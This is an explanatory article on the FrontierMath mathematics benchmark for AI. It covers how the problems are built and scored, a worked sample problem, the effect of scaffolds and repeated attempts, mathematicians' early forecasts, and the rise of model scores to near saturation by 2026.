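# FrontierMath: how hard it was said to be, and how fast AI scores rose

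## What FrontierMath is and how it is scored

FrontierMath is a benchmark, or standard test, of several hundred difficult mathematics problems for artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Epoch AI, a research institute that studies the progress of AI, released it in November 2024. Nearly all the problems are secret, each has a definite answer, and a computer program marks the answers. At its release, the best AI models solved fewer than 2% of the problems. By October 2025 the best single run had scored 29%, as Epoch AI reported in *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025), and later models scored higher. Mathematicians and AI researchers disagree about what the rise shows, and much of the disagreement stems from how the test works.

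Epoch AI built the benchmark because older ones were saturated, meaning that top scores were too close to the maximum to separate better models from worse ones. *FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024), which announced the project, noted that top models already scored above 90% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and on MATH, a set of high-school competition problems. More than 60 mathematicians wrote or reviewed problems for the new set. They included professors, question writers for the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO, the main contest for school pupils) and winners of the Fields Medal, a top honour in mathematics. Epoch AI explained in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* that OpenAI commissioned the 300 problems at the core of the set.

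The problems range from number theory that needs heavy computation to abstract questions in algebraic geometry and category theory. A typical one takes a specialist hours, and the hardest take days. Besiroglu and colleagues first tested six language models on them, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-preview, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. None solved more than 2% of the problems, although all six could write and run code as they worked.

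Every FrontierMath problem has to be new and unpublished. If a test problem and its answer appear in the text a language model was trained on, a correct reply may show only that the model was trained on that problem. Researchers call this contamination. A computer also has to be able to check the answer, so problems cannot ask for a proof. The answer must be a number or some other object that a program can compare with the correct one.

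### A sample problem

Epoch AI has published five examples with solutions in *FrontierMath problems*, one from each fifth of the difficulty range. The second easiest, labeled "medium-low", requires counting matrices.

Take four invertible matrices, A₁ to A₄, each with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns of complex numbers. A matrix of this size transforms a space of 1,000 dimensions, and multiplying two matrices means carrying out one transformation after the other. The problem puts these conditions on the four:

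- Each matrix undoes itself: applying it twice changes nothing.
- For the pairs A₁ and A₂, A₂ and A₄, and A₄ and A₃, doing the one, the other and the one again has the same effect as the other, the one and the other. In symbols, A₁A₂A₁ = A₂A₁A₂, and likewise for the other two pairs.
- In every remaining pair the order of multiplication makes no difference.

Infinitely many quadruples of matrices meet these conditions. Two quadruples count as the same if a single change of coordinates, applied to all four matrices, turns one into the other. The task is to find how many different quadruples remain.

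The solution depends on recognising that the conditions are exactly the rules for swapping neighbours in a row of five objects. Swapping the same two neighbours twice restores the row, swaps of separate pairs can be done in either order, and overlapping swaps obey the ABA = BAB rule. The matrices A₁, A₂, A₄ and A₃, in that order, correspond to the four possible swaps. The rearrangements of five objects form the symmetric group S₅, so each foursome of matrices gives a way for S₅ to act on a 1,000-dimensional space, called a representation of S₅.

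From there the solver can use textbook facts. Every such representation breaks up into indivisible ones, of which S₅ has seven, with dimensions 1, 1, 4, 4, 5, 5 and 6. Two representations agree up to a change of coordinates exactly when they contain the same number of each. So the question about matrices has turned into one about making change: in how many ways can coins worth 1, 4, 5 and 6 add up to 1,000, if the coins worth 1, 4 and 5 each come in two colours? The number is the coefficient of t¹⁰⁰⁰ in the power series of

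1 / ((1 − t)² (1 − t⁴)² (1 − t⁵)² (1 − t⁶)),

and a few lines of code give it as 625,243,878,951.

(The printed problem has a slip in it. It states its conditions for ordered pairs, and read to the letter they make the three linked pairs commute as well. All four matrices then have to be equal, and the count drops to 1,001. Epoch AI's solution follows the intended reading.)

Nobody would guess a twelve-digit number like this. An almost correct argument also earns no credit, because a solver who forgets one of the two five-dimensional pieces gets a different total. Besiroglu and colleagues call this property "guessproof". They require that a solver who has not done the mathematics have less than a 1% chance of guessing the answer, so a question whose answer is likely to be 0, 1 or 2 would fail. Reviewers check each problem against this rule.

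The rule works well against blind guesses but less well against educated ones, as a harder sample problem shows. It asks for a polynomial p of degree 19 such that the equation p(x) = p(y) splits into at least three separate curves, not all of them straight lines. A few more conditions fix the scale, and the solver has to report the value of p at 19, which has 25 digits. Most of Epoch AI's solution proves that only one polynomial meets these conditions, a rescaled version of one of the well-known Chebyshev polynomials. But a solver who happens to think of that family, and sees that the polynomial of degree 19 fits, can skip the proof and still get credit.

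Contributors also differed in how strictly they applied the rule. One said in the discussion of *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* that they had treated it as a critical constraint when writing problems, but found that the problems vary greatly in how guessable they are. The same contributor said that the mathematician Daniel Litt, who also contributed, had not fully taken in the requirement.

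### How the design departs from the Olympiad

In *FrontierMath* (vEnhance, 2024), Evan Chen, who has marked IMO papers as a coordinator, compared the benchmark with competition mathematics just after its release. Olympiad setters usually want a problem to demand a new idea. They also want it to take little work once the idea is found, because contestants have only pencil and paper, and to be elementary, because contestants cannot look anything up. FrontierMath also demands a new idea but reverses the other two preferences. Its problems are written for an imagined solver with a Python console and a large library, so they can require long calculations and obscure theory.

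Chen thinks short answers can work because the solver has a computer. Many IMO problems ask for a proof rather than an answer, and those with answers tend to have ones that are easy to guess and hard to prove, so human markers read the proofs. If the solver has a computer, the setter can ask for a number that can be found only by understanding the problem's structure and writing a program that exploits it. Programming contests and the puzzle site Project Euler already work this way, with solvers implementing an algorithm instead of writing a proof. Chen conceded that this is not a perfect replacement, but from what he saw, the organisers were ruthless in rejecting problems whose answers a solver could extrapolate from a pattern.

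Epoch AI rates the difficulty of each problem along similar lines, according to a thread by Elliot Glazer, a mathematician at the institute, summarised in Second Thoughts' *LLMs Fight With Both Hands Tied Behind Their Back*. The background rating indicates how much mathematics the solver must already know, from advanced high school to research level. The creativity rating estimates how many hours an expert would need to find the key ideas, and the execution rating estimates how many more hours it would take to compute the answer. In the matrix problem, the creative step is spotting S₅, and execution is trivial for anyone with a computer. The ratings measure human effort, though, and language models may find different things difficult. For example, a model that has absorbed most of the published literature may not be hindered at all by a problem that requires a lot of background.

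### What happens in a test

Epoch AI has published the full instructions that models receive, most recently with *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026).

1. The model receives the problem, the rules and the type of answer to give, often an integer or an object from SymPy, a Python library for symbolic algebra. A SymPy object can hold an exact expression, such as a square root, with no rounding.
2. It reasons in text and can run Python code as often as it likes. Each piece of code may take up to 30 seconds and starts from a blank slate, so the model has to define everything again each time. It has the usual libraries for numerical work, graphs, finite fields and p-adic numbers.
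3. When it is confident, it submits a short Python function named "answer", which takes no input and returns the result. For the matrix problem the function could return the twelve-digit number outright or compute the coefficient on the spot.
4. Epoch AI's software runs the function, again for at most 30 seconds, and a script compares the result with the known solution.

A correct answer earns one point, and a wrong or missing answer earns none. Our World in Data's *Share of FrontierMath problems solved correctly by AI models* (2026) also describes the scoring as all-or-nothing, with no partial credit for a good approach. The instructions ask the model to explain its reasoning before it submits an answer, but the explanation doesn't affect the score, so a model can earn the point with a lucky guess or miss it because of an arithmetic slip at the end of an otherwise flawless derivation.

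The model also has a limit on the total number of tokens (word fragments) it can read and write. After 660,000 tokens, it has to submit an answer in its next message, and at 1,000,000 the session ends whether it has submitted or not.

### What can move a score

The models that did well on FrontierMath are mostly reasoning models, which are language models trained to work through a long chain of thought before answering. Developers train them by reinforcement learning, a method that rewards successful attempts. The written record of the chain is called the reasoning trace. Test-time compute is the computation a model uses to answer a problem, as opposed to the computation used to train it, and a longer chain uses more of it. Many developers let users turn it up or down. When Epoch AI ran OpenAI's GPT-5 under Epoch's standard 2025 conditions, the model scored 25% on the "medium" setting and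 27% on "high", a difference of about six problems, which is small enough to be chance.

Scores also depend on the software around the model, called the scaffold, which comprises the prompt, the tools, the token limit and the way of submitting answers. In November 2025 Epoch AI raised the token limit tenfold because models were running out of tokens more and more often, according to the change log in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*. Under the old limit of 100,000 tokens, GPT-5 scored 25% and ran over on 3% of the problems. Under the new limit it scored 29% and never ran over. The higher limit probably does not explain the whole gain, since the old one had cut the model off on only 3% of the problems, and scores vary by a few points from run to run anyway.

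The tools a model can use can also affect its score. In October 2025 Epoch AI pooled all the runs it had on file and found 14 problems that only OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent had solved. ChatGPT Agent was also the only system in the pool that could search the web. Epoch AI considers searching fair. It noted in *FrontierMath Tier 4* that the problems are not public, and its rules allow models to look up mathematics papers. However, its standard instructions for FrontierMath provide only Python. For a separate collection of unsolved problems, Epoch AI uses a scaffold with web search, a command line and four runs per problem, as it describes in *About FrontierMath* (2026).

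Then there is the number of attempts. Pass@1 is the share of problems a model solves in a single attempt, and pass@N is the share it solves at least once in N attempts. The two can lie far apart. Epoch AI ran GPT-5 on the base set 32 times, with these results:

| Attempts (N) | Share solved at least once |
|---|---|
| 1 | 29% |
| 2 | 35% |
| 4 | 39% |
| 8 | 43% |
| 16 | 45% |
| 32 | 46% |

Each doubling of the attempts added less than the one before. The 46% figure for 32 attempts is the share of problems the model solved at least once. A user who asked 32 times could not count on getting that many right, because they would still have to know which answer to believe. The guessproof rule is essential to this measure, because 32 tries at each question on a multiple-choice test would solve nearly everything by luck.

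Human results show the same gap. *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* describes an experiment in which Epoch AI gave 23 of the problems to eight teams of strong mathematics students and subject experts. The average team solved 19% of them, but 35% were solved by at least one team. Comparing a model's single attempt with the 35% would favor the humans, and comparing its pass@32 with the 19% would favor the model.

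### Tiers and versions

A score of 25% is hard to interpret without knowing which problems the model solved, because they vary widely in difficulty. Epoch AI calls the base set Tiers 1–3 and puts Tier 1 at roughly undergraduate level, Tier 2 at graduate level and Tier 3 at research level. Tier 4 is a later expansion set of exceptionally hard problems. However, *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* describes the hardest problems in the base set as exploratory problems for an advanced graduate student and reserves "research-level" for Tier 4.

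The mix within the base set has also changed, making the set harder on average. In November 2024 about 25% of its problems were in Tier 1, 50% in Tier 2 and 25% in Tier 3. By February 2025 the shares were 20%, 40% and 40%. Going by these shares, about 75 of the 120 problems that Epoch AI added between the two dates were in Tier 3. A model could in principle have scored 25% on the earlier version by solving every Tier 1 (undergraduate-level) problem and nothing else, while on the later version it would also have needed to solve an eighth of Tier 2. In practice, models don't finish one tier before solving problems in the next, though they do solve a larger share of the lower tiers.

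| Version | Tiers 1–3 | Tier 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | 180 | – | 180 |
| February 2025 | 300 | – | 300 |
| July 2025 | 300 | 50 | 350 |
| June 2026 (v2) | 295 | 43 | 338 |

The first result, under 2%, came from an even earlier version, from October 2024. The last row describes the set after 12 June 2026, when Epoch AI released a revision, called v2, that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. The set before that revision is called v1, and scores on the two are not directly comparable.

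Epoch AI has made twelve problems public and normally reports scores on the rest, which in v2 are 285 problems in Tiers 1–3 (the base set) and 41 in Tier 4. One more correct answer therefore adds about a third of a percentage point on the base set and almost two and a half points on Tier 4. Because Tier 4 has fewer problems, its scores also have a wider margin of error. On v1, Epoch AI gave Google's Gemini 3 Pro 38% on the base set, plus or minus 3 points, and 19% on Tier 4, plus or minus 6.

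## The view that the problems would hold out for years

In *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026), Yang-Hui He, who works on geometry and string theory, recalls a feeling at the launch that FrontierMath "would be safe for years" and that machines would not get past 5%. But he joined the project only in May 2025 and wrote this more than a year after that, so the recollection is weak evidence of what anyone predicted in 2024. Mathematicians' statements at the time were more careful and addressed separate questions. Some said that the problems were very hard for people, and some said how long AI would need to solve them. Others were asked when AI would be able to do mathematical research by itself, which is a much bigger task.

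### Hard for people

The announcement of 8 November 2024 included comments from two Fields Medal winners, Terence Tao and Timothy Gowers. According to Besiroglu and colleagues, both had reviewed "some of the research-level problems". Tao called these "extremely challenging". He thought that in the near term, basically the only way to solve them without a real expert in the area was to find a semi-expert, such as a graduate student in a related field, and perhaps add "some combination of a modern AI and lots of other algebra packages". Gowers said that the questions "all looked like things I had no idea how to solve" and seemed to be at a different level of difficulty from International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) problems.

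Tao and Gowers had looked at some of the problems in Tier 3, the research-level tier, which then held only about 45 of the 180 problems. Their comments were not about the whole set, so they would remain true even if a model solved every undergraduate and graduate problem in the other two tiers.

Gowers also said he was stumped because the questions were "not really in my area". Mathematicians specialise, and an outsider can take years to learn the theory behind a single research problem. A language model may not be hindered by missing background at all, so a Fields medallist's failure to solve a problem from another field is good evidence that it is hard for people, but much weaker evidence that it will be hard for a model.

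Evan Chen's comparison with the Olympiad, published two days after the announcement, supports the same view. Chen noted that an AI system can use computers and "look things up" in its training data. Machines are therefore strong at long calculations and obscure theory, and the main obstacle left is the need for a new idea. Chen did not predict in the post when AI would overcome it.

Epoch AI had tried to make the problems hard. Savitsky (2024), in the *Science* article *'Brutal' math test raises the bar for AI*, reported that the organisers paid experts a few hundred dollars to write original problems and asked them to make these "as brutal as possible".

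### How long AI would need

A more definite forecast is also attributed to Tao, that the problems would "resist AIs for several years". It appears neither in the November announcement nor in the longer article that Epoch AI based on its interviews with mathematicians. Wolf (July 2025) quoted it in *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics*, citing Epoch AI, and applied it to the Tier 3 problems. If Wolf's reading is right, Tao was again talking about the hardest part of the base set, and a model could score well above 50% on the whole set without solving any of the problems he meant.

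Tao discussed AI and mathematics with Mark Chen, then OpenAI's senior vice president of research, in a public conversation on 3 December 2024, transcribed in OpenAI's *The Future of Math with o1 Reasoning* (2025). He said it would take "quite a few more breakthroughs" before AI tools were solving research-level questions autonomously, but did not say how many years that would take. When Mark Chen said he hoped OpenAI's research would prove Tao wrong, Tao replied that he would love that.

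Tao also said that progress had both exceeded and fallen short of his expectations, and that AI had already done many tasks he had not thought "doable for several years". When an audience member asked what hard limits the models faced on unsolved problems, he thought there were remarkably few. "We don't actually know what's hard," he said, because every year someone solves a problem that others had believed impossible.

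Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, told Savitsky that AI was "a long way away" from being able to answer the questions, but added that he had been wrong before. Elliot Glazer, who led the benchmark study at Epoch AI, expected AI to master the test within his lifetime. Igor Pak, a mathematician at UCLA quoted by Wolf, thought AI would solve some problems within five or ten years but might not solve others for fifty.

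Epoch AI's own announcement does not say how long the problems would hold out. Besiroglu and colleagues wrote of a "substantial gap" between the models and the collective ability of mathematicians, and expected the benchmark to become "increasingly valuable as AI systems advance". This implies that the test would stay useful for some time, but not that scores would stay low. They also promised regular evaluations to show how mathematical ability improved over time and with scale, which would be of little use if every model kept scoring 2%.

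### When AI would do research on its own

The longest timelines come from Epoch AI's interviews with Tao, Gowers, Evan Chen and Richard Borcherds, another Fields medallist. They date from late 2024, since Epoch AI discusses o1, the reasoning model that OpenAI released that September, but not o3, which followed in December. The interviews were about the future of mathematical research, and FrontierMath comes up only near the end of the article. Epoch AI does not say there that Borcherds had seen any of the problems.

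All four agreed that AI could in principle automate research. Borcherds expected it to overtake humans "not in the next year, and almost certainly in the next 100 years", and settled on about ten. Asked whether AI would do research unassisted within three to four years, Tao said, "I don't see that happening." He thought mathematicians would first need a lot of experience working with AI. He allowed that full automation might be possible within a decade, but with massive investment, along the lines of a "Manhattan project". Gowers expected that AI would eventually be able to do everything a human mathematician does, but didn't say when. Epoch AI reports no date from Evan Chen either, though he expected language models to be very good at proposing new conjectures, because they can search across more fields than any one person follows.

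In the December conversation, Tao also said that mathematicians would still be writing papers, refereeing and teaching for at least another decade or two, and that AI would not take over completely for many decades. Part of his reason was that mathematicians are slow to change and still use chalk and blackboards. His prediction could therefore hold even if AI were able to do the work much earlier.

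None of these dates is a forecast for FrontierMath. On FrontierMath, a model only has to answer a precise question that someone else has chosen and already solved, while a researcher has to find a question worth asking, may not know whether the statement is true, and has to produce a proof that convinces others. Epoch AI made a similar distinction, writing that solving its problems was "not quite the same as constructing original proofs". Buzzard was less inclined to separate the two, telling Savitsky that if a system could ace the problem set, "then it's game over for mathematicians".

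In 2026 Tao still expected teams of humans and AIs to dominate mathematics "for a lot longer", as he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, according to the news site Hvylya. The three to four years in his original forecast end in late 2027 or 2028. The forecast now looks less likely to hold, because AI alone had solved five open research problems from a later Epoch AI collection by autumn 2026, according to Yang-Hui He. However, people chose those problems, and choosing problems is also part of research.

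### Why the problems looked safe

The mathematicians gave reasons as well as dates, mostly in connection with research, and the reasons carry over in part to the hardest benchmark problems. Put together, they make this argument:

1. Language models do well where they have plenty of relevant training data.
2. On a research-level topic there may be only a dozen relevant papers.
3. Those papers contain finished proofs and leave out the failed attempts from which their authors learned.
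4. Models do not make up for this by learning from failures of their own.
5. They will therefore keep failing on research-level problems until somebody finds a new source of data or a new way to train them.

The figure of a dozen papers is Tao's, and Evan Chen likewise told Epoch AI that specialised fields suffer from "a lack of training material". Tao had some direct evidence that this mattered from a project he was running to settle about 20 million small mathematical questions, a task he had thought ideal for AI. Traditional brute-force computation handled perhaps 99% of them. He told OpenAI's audience that the AI tools people tried could also settle much of this easy part, but contributed little to the hard questions that remained. He added that this might just reflect the technology of the day.

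That is a fair test of AI on questions whose answers nobody knows, but it is less informative about problems with known solutions. Tao said AI has trouble in situations where a mathematician meets a new object, knows five or six facts about it and a few examples, sees a vague analogy with something else, and has to decide what to do next. A FrontierMath problem, by contrast, comes with a full definition and a guarantee that some method works. That method may also be far better documented than the question. The sample problem about four matrices needed only textbook facts once the solver had spotted S₅, though Tier 3 problems presumably depend more on topics with few papers. Even so, the number of papers on a topic is an uncertain guide to how much relevant knowledge a model can apply to it.

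Tao was just as worried about the lack of a record of failed attempts. Mathematicians "only publish our best proofs of our best theorems", he told Epoch AI, while graduate students spend years trying things that don't work and hearing from experts why. In his own teaching, a proof he had prepared sometimes broke down, and he had to repair it on the spot by changing a hypothesis or working out an example. Students later told him that these were the most valuable classes he ever gave.

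But developers can generate failed proofs themselves instead of waiting for mathematicians to publish their mistakes. AlphaProof, the Google DeepMind system that had reached silver-medal standard at the IMO that summer, worked in a formal language in which a computer can check every step. Tao told the December audience that DeepMind had generated many synthetic proofs, including many failed ones, and that the failures were "part of the secret". So a way around the third premise already existed when the benchmark came out. Tao also said that AlphaProof could need three days of computing for a proof, and that he did not think the approach scaled. No one had shown that it would work on research-level material.

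Tao told Epoch AI that the models could suggest plausible strategies but, when one failed, were poor at the next step, "what lessons do you learn from that failure to adjust your strategy". The Decoder, an AI news site, reports a related remark that a graduate student who fails completely can still learn, while an AI model often returns to its earlier method after being corrected and starts every new session from scratch.

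Forgetting everything between sessions is a serious handicap in a research career, where one project prepares a person for the next, but it hardly matters on a benchmark that presents each problem separately. Failing to change course within a single attempt matters a great deal in both research and the benchmark, and OpenAI was already training its models to do better at it. Mark Chen said in the December conversation that reinforcement learning has a model learn from its mistakes, and that showing it examples of correct reasoning is not enough.

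Epoch AI saw the same possibility. It listed the mathematicians' suggested remedies and added one that none of them had mentioned, which was to use reinforcement learning to improve a model's chains of reasoning. OpenAI had done this with o1, and Epoch AI wrote that the method helped models find and fix mistakes and break hard problems into simpler ones. It left open whether this would be enough. So in late 2024, the people who built the benchmark had already given reason to doubt the fourth premise.

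But nobody had yet shown that the remedy would work on problems this hard. Tao had tried o1 on a problem in complex analysis and compared the experience to advising a mediocre graduate student. He thought one or two more rounds of improvement, along with better tools, might make such a model really useful in research. On FrontierMath itself, the early version of o1 had done no better than an ordinary language model.

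### The scores at the launch

Live Science's *Mathematicians devised novel problems to challenge advanced AIs' reasoning skills* gives the result for each of the six models that Epoch AI tested:

| Model | Developer | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Google | 2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic | 2% |
| o1-preview | OpenAI | 1% |
| o1-mini | OpenAI | 1% |
| GPT-4o | OpenAI | 1% |
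| Grok-2 Beta | xAI | 0% |

Two of these, o1-preview and o1-mini, were reasoning models. Someone who believed in reinforcement learning might have expected them to stand out, but they did not. This was the best evidence available to anyone who doubted that longer chains of thought would be enough.

Savitsky puts the test at about 150 questions, so a score of 2% means about three correct answers and 1% means one or two. At the usual 95% confidence level, a model that solves three of 150 problems could have a true success rate anywhere from 0.4% to almost 6%, and a model that solves none could still have a rate as high as about 2.4%. Live Science reports that the researchers warned that a single correct answer could have an outsize effect on a model's score. All six models clearly did badly, but their order is almost no evidence of which is better, and o1-preview's failure to beat GPT-4o is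 weaker evidence than it looks.

Even the few problems that models solved did not all require mathematical understanding. For one of them, a few simple simulations were enough to guess the answer accurately without any deeper insight. The researchers argued that such guessing could not solve many of the problems, since it had failed on nearly all the others.

Besiroglu and colleagues wrote that their set-up gave the models "ample thinking time". Savitsky reports that the models had between 20 seconds and one minute per question, with prompts urging them to keep working. A minute of computing is not the same as a minute of human thought, but it is a small allowance for problems that take specialists hours or days, and people in the field already knew that a larger allowance could change results. Mark Chen said in December that an OpenAI model had reached gold-medal level on problems from the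 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest, only when it could make 10,000 attempts at each. Neither the launch scores nor any other evidence showed whether the six models would have solved many more FrontierMath problems with more time.

A single round of scores also cannot show how fast scores will rise. Because the marking is all-or-nothing, a model that nearly solves each of a hundred problems scores zero, the same as one that understands none of them. Recent results on other tests gave some reason to expect scores to rise. Epoch AI later wrote that high-school mathematics was still a challenge for AI in mid-2024, and by that autumn the older mathematics benchmarks were saturated. A forecaster who gave more weight to that change than to the 2% would have expected high scores on FrontierMath sooner.

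### The chess players who expected a wall

Borcherds, whose guess of ten years was among the more definite, told Epoch AI that he gave little weight to mathematicians who said AI would never manage certain things because it did not really understand. Strong chess players had told him 20 or 30 years earlier that computers would never understand some things about chess and would stop improving fairly soon. The computers kept improving, and Borcherds would not be surprised if the same happened in mathematics.

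The comparison with chess is an argument against "never", but it leaves the timing open. It also fits the benchmark better than research, which Borcherds was discussing. Chess has fixed rules and every game has a result, so a program can play millions of games and find out each time whether it won. A FrontierMath problem likewise has a definite answer that a computer can check. Research often allows no such check unless someone has stated the problem in a formal language, and no program can easily tell a good question from a dull one.

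Tao drew a different lesson from the chess story, telling OpenAI's audience that people still play and now use chess engines to re-examine century-old maxims. He expected mathematicians to lose some skills and gain others in the same way. Gowers had already been surprised once, by AlphaProof, whose abilities he called "very impressive, and well beyond what I thought was state of the art".

Yang-Hui He recalls that in 2020 Christian Szegedy, an AI researcher, concluded that computers should surpass humans at proving theorems by 2030, because they had done so at chess in the 1990s and at Go in the 2010s. Yang-Hui He and his colleagues took this for a joke at the time, since it rested on two data points. He now thinks the estimate was too conservative.

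## The view that the scores recorded fast and real progress

When Epoch AI released a separate collection of unsolved problems in January 2026, it wrote that AI's mathematical abilities had "come far and fast". It said that by the end of 2025, AI systems were solving problems that only the best human experts were supposed to be able to solve. The claims grew bolder in September 2026, after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and the model solved the only Tier 4 problem that no AI had yet solved. The Chinese outlet QbitAI reported this in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！* (2026) ("The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!"). Greg Burnham of Epoch AI described the moment as "end of one era, start of another" in a comment that appears in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*.

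The main evidence for this view is the record of scores on the base set.

### The record on Tiers 1–3

| Date | Model | Score | Tested by | Version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Best of six models | under 2% | Epoch AI | v1, early set |
| December 2024 | o3 | 25% | OpenAI | v1, early set |
| Early 2025 | o3-mini | 32% | OpenAI | v1 |
| 2025 | o3 | 19% | Epoch AI | v1 |
| September 2025 | o4-mini | under 25% | Epoch AI | v1 |
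| September 2025 | GPT-5 | 25% | Epoch AI | v1 |
| October 2025 | GPT-5, ten times the tokens | 29% | Epoch AI | v1 |
| October 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | 29% | Epoch AI | v1 |
| Late 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 38% | Epoch AI | v1 |
| End of 2025 | Best model to date | 41% | Epoch AI | v1 |
| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 50% | Epoch AI | v1 |
| 12 June 2026 | *v2 replaces v1: scores above and below this line are not comparable* | | | |
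| Mid-2026 | Claude Fable 5 | about 87% | – | v2 |
| By September 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | about 89% | – | v2 |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | about 94% | – | v2 |

OpenAI's two early figures, which come from tests it ran itself, don't fit the rest of the series. Epoch AI's *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* says that a stronger scaffold, more test-time compute or a different set of problems might explain why OpenAI's o3-mini score was so much higher than Epoch AI's own. Epoch AI never measured more than 18.7% for o3, according to its *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, which also puts the best score at the end of 2025 at 40.7%. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) gives the ranking as of September 2025, with GPT-5 first at 24.83% and OpenAI's o4-mini second.

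Without OpenAI's own tests, the scores show a steadier climb, from under 2% to 50% in sixteen months, with no sudden jump in December 2024. The climb may have been a little steeper than it looks, because Epoch AI made the problem set harder on average in early 2025.

The v2 scores are approximate and less well documented than the others. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, it published a Tier 4 score of 97.6% but no score for the base set. It also listed Tier 4 scores of 87.8% for Claude Fable 5 and 83.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol, so one would expect scores in the high eighties or above on the easier tiers.

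Part of the rise from GPT-5.4 Pro's 50% to Claude Fable 5's 87% came from Epoch AI's corrections to the benchmark. The corrections raised scores across the board and left the rankings broadly the same, according to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, which collects Epoch AI's posts. A chart joining the two scores would therefore exaggerate the progress made in those three months. Epoch AI has since added v2 scores for a selection of older models, which is the right way to compare them with new ones.

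Other developers' models also made progress, which matters because OpenAI funded the benchmark and has many of the problems. Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think equalled GPT-5's 29% in October 2025, and Gemini 3 Pro later passed it. Also in October, Epoch AI pooled 127 runs by models from several developers and found that 165 of the 290 private problems had been solved at least once. It sorted the runs into six groups, mostly by model, and 140 of the 165 problems had been solved in at least two groups, so a problem that one model could solve could probably be solved by another. If OpenAI's scores had come mainly from having seen the problems, its models should have solved many that Google's could not.

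OpenAI's own results hold up under a similar partial check. OpenAI doesn't have the solutions to 53 of the 290 private problems, and GPT-5.4 Pro solved 42% of those, as Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports. It solved 52% of the rest. With only 53 problems in one group, a ten-point gap could be due to chance, so the result doesn't show whether access to the solutions made a difference. But 42% is more than twenty times the best score at the launch.

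### From launch to saturation in 22 months

There is no agreed percentage at which a benchmark counts as saturated, but the number of problems gives some idea. On 285 problems, a score of 89% has a margin of error of about 3.6 points at 95% confidence, so the test can't distinguish Claude Fable 5 at 87% from GPT-5.6 Sol at 89%. GPT-6 Astra's 94% leaves about 17 problems unsolved, and a better model has even less room to improve if any of those still have wrong answers on file.

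Counting from the announcement on 8 November 2024, and using OpenAI's o3 result only for the first line:

| Score on Tiers 1–3 | First reached | Time since launch |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | December 2024 (OpenAI's test) | 6 weeks |
| 25% | by September 2025 (Epoch AI's test) | 10 months |
| 40% | by the end of 2025 | under 14 months |
| 50% | March 2026 | 16 months |
| 80% | about June 2026 (v2) | 19 months |
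| 90% | September 2026 (v2) | 22 months |

The last date is based on the release of GPT-6 Astra, which the software developer Simon Willison recorded on 3 September (Willison (2026), in *GPT‑6 Astra*). "Several years" is imprecise, but few people would use it to describe 22 months.

### What produced the gains

People who think the gains are real usually credit reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, more test-time compute, and better use of tools, though the evidence is uneven.

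The evidence that reinforcement learning caused the rise in scores is mostly circumstantial. The models that did well after December 2024 were mainly reasoning models, and OpenAI attributes GPT-6 Astra to "big bets across pre-training, reinforcement learning, and alignment". OpenAI is also crediting pre-training, the earlier stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text, without saying how much each stage contributed to mathematics. If reinforcement learning is the explanation, it also had to improve considerably after o1-preview, which did no better than GPT-4o when FrontierMath launched.

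There is a plausible reason why it would pay off so quickly once it did. Epoch AI suggests a crude model of a hard problem: the solver has to get k steps right in a row and has the same probability p of getting each one right, so that

P(solved) = pᵏ.

With ten steps and an even chance at each, the solver succeeds on average once in 1,024 attempts, and would need about 709 attempts for a 50% chance of at least one success. If the chance at each step rises to 90%, the chance of solving the problem in a single attempt rises to 35%. At 95% per step it is 60%, and at 99% it is 90%. These numbers are only an illustration, because real steps are not independent and a good solver goes back to repair mistakes, but they show how a model that becomes moderately more reliable at each step can go from almost never solving a problem to usually solving it. Training that rewards a model only when its final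 answer is correct favours this sort of reliability, and FrontierMath, which gives no partial credit, measures it.

Epoch AI's experiments from October 2025 partly fit this picture. GPT-5 solved 49 more problems over 32 runs than in a single run, so it could solve many problems that it often missed. Making a model more reliable on those problems would raise its score without giving it any new ability. GPT-5.4 Pro's score of 50% five months later corresponds to about 145 problems, fewer than the 165 that one model or another had solved by October. So the whole rise from 29% to 50% could, in principle, have come from better reliability.

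The later scores can't be explained that way. Claude Fable 5's 87% is about 248 problems, at least 83 more than all the models of October 2025 had solved between them. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* records corrections to 123 problems in the base set, so some of the additional problems may have been unsolvable before only because the answer on file was wrong or the question was unclear. The totals alone don't show how many were new achievements, because that depends on which of the corrected problems couldn't have been solved before.

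The evidence for the role of test-time compute is more direct. OpenAI's announcement of o3 included two results on FrontierMath, about 8% and about 25%, which apparently differed in how much computation the model used. A note on the Manifold prediction market *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?* gives a rough guess at the costs, based on what o3 had spent on another benchmark. It puts them at about $20 a problem for the lower score and $10,000 for the higher one. If that is anywhere near right, OpenAI paid about 500 times as much to triple the score. Google DeepMind's research system for mathematicians also benefited from a generous budget. *AI co-mathematician* (2026) reports that the system solved 23 of 48 Tier 4 problems (48%) with its own tools and no limit on tokens or calls to the model, compared with 38% for GPT-5.4 Pro. The two systems use different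 models, so the comparison doesn't show how much the budget helped.

But more attempts by the same model would not have been enough to saturate the test. Epoch AI estimated from the shrinking gains of GPT-5's repeated runs that the model would never get past 50%, however often it tried. As a check, it gave GPT-5 100 more attempts, on top of the original 32, at each of ten problems that no model had solved. None succeeded. Repeated attempts differ from one long chain of thought, which can build on its own partial results, but this is still good evidence that the models of 2026 could do things that GPT-5 could not.

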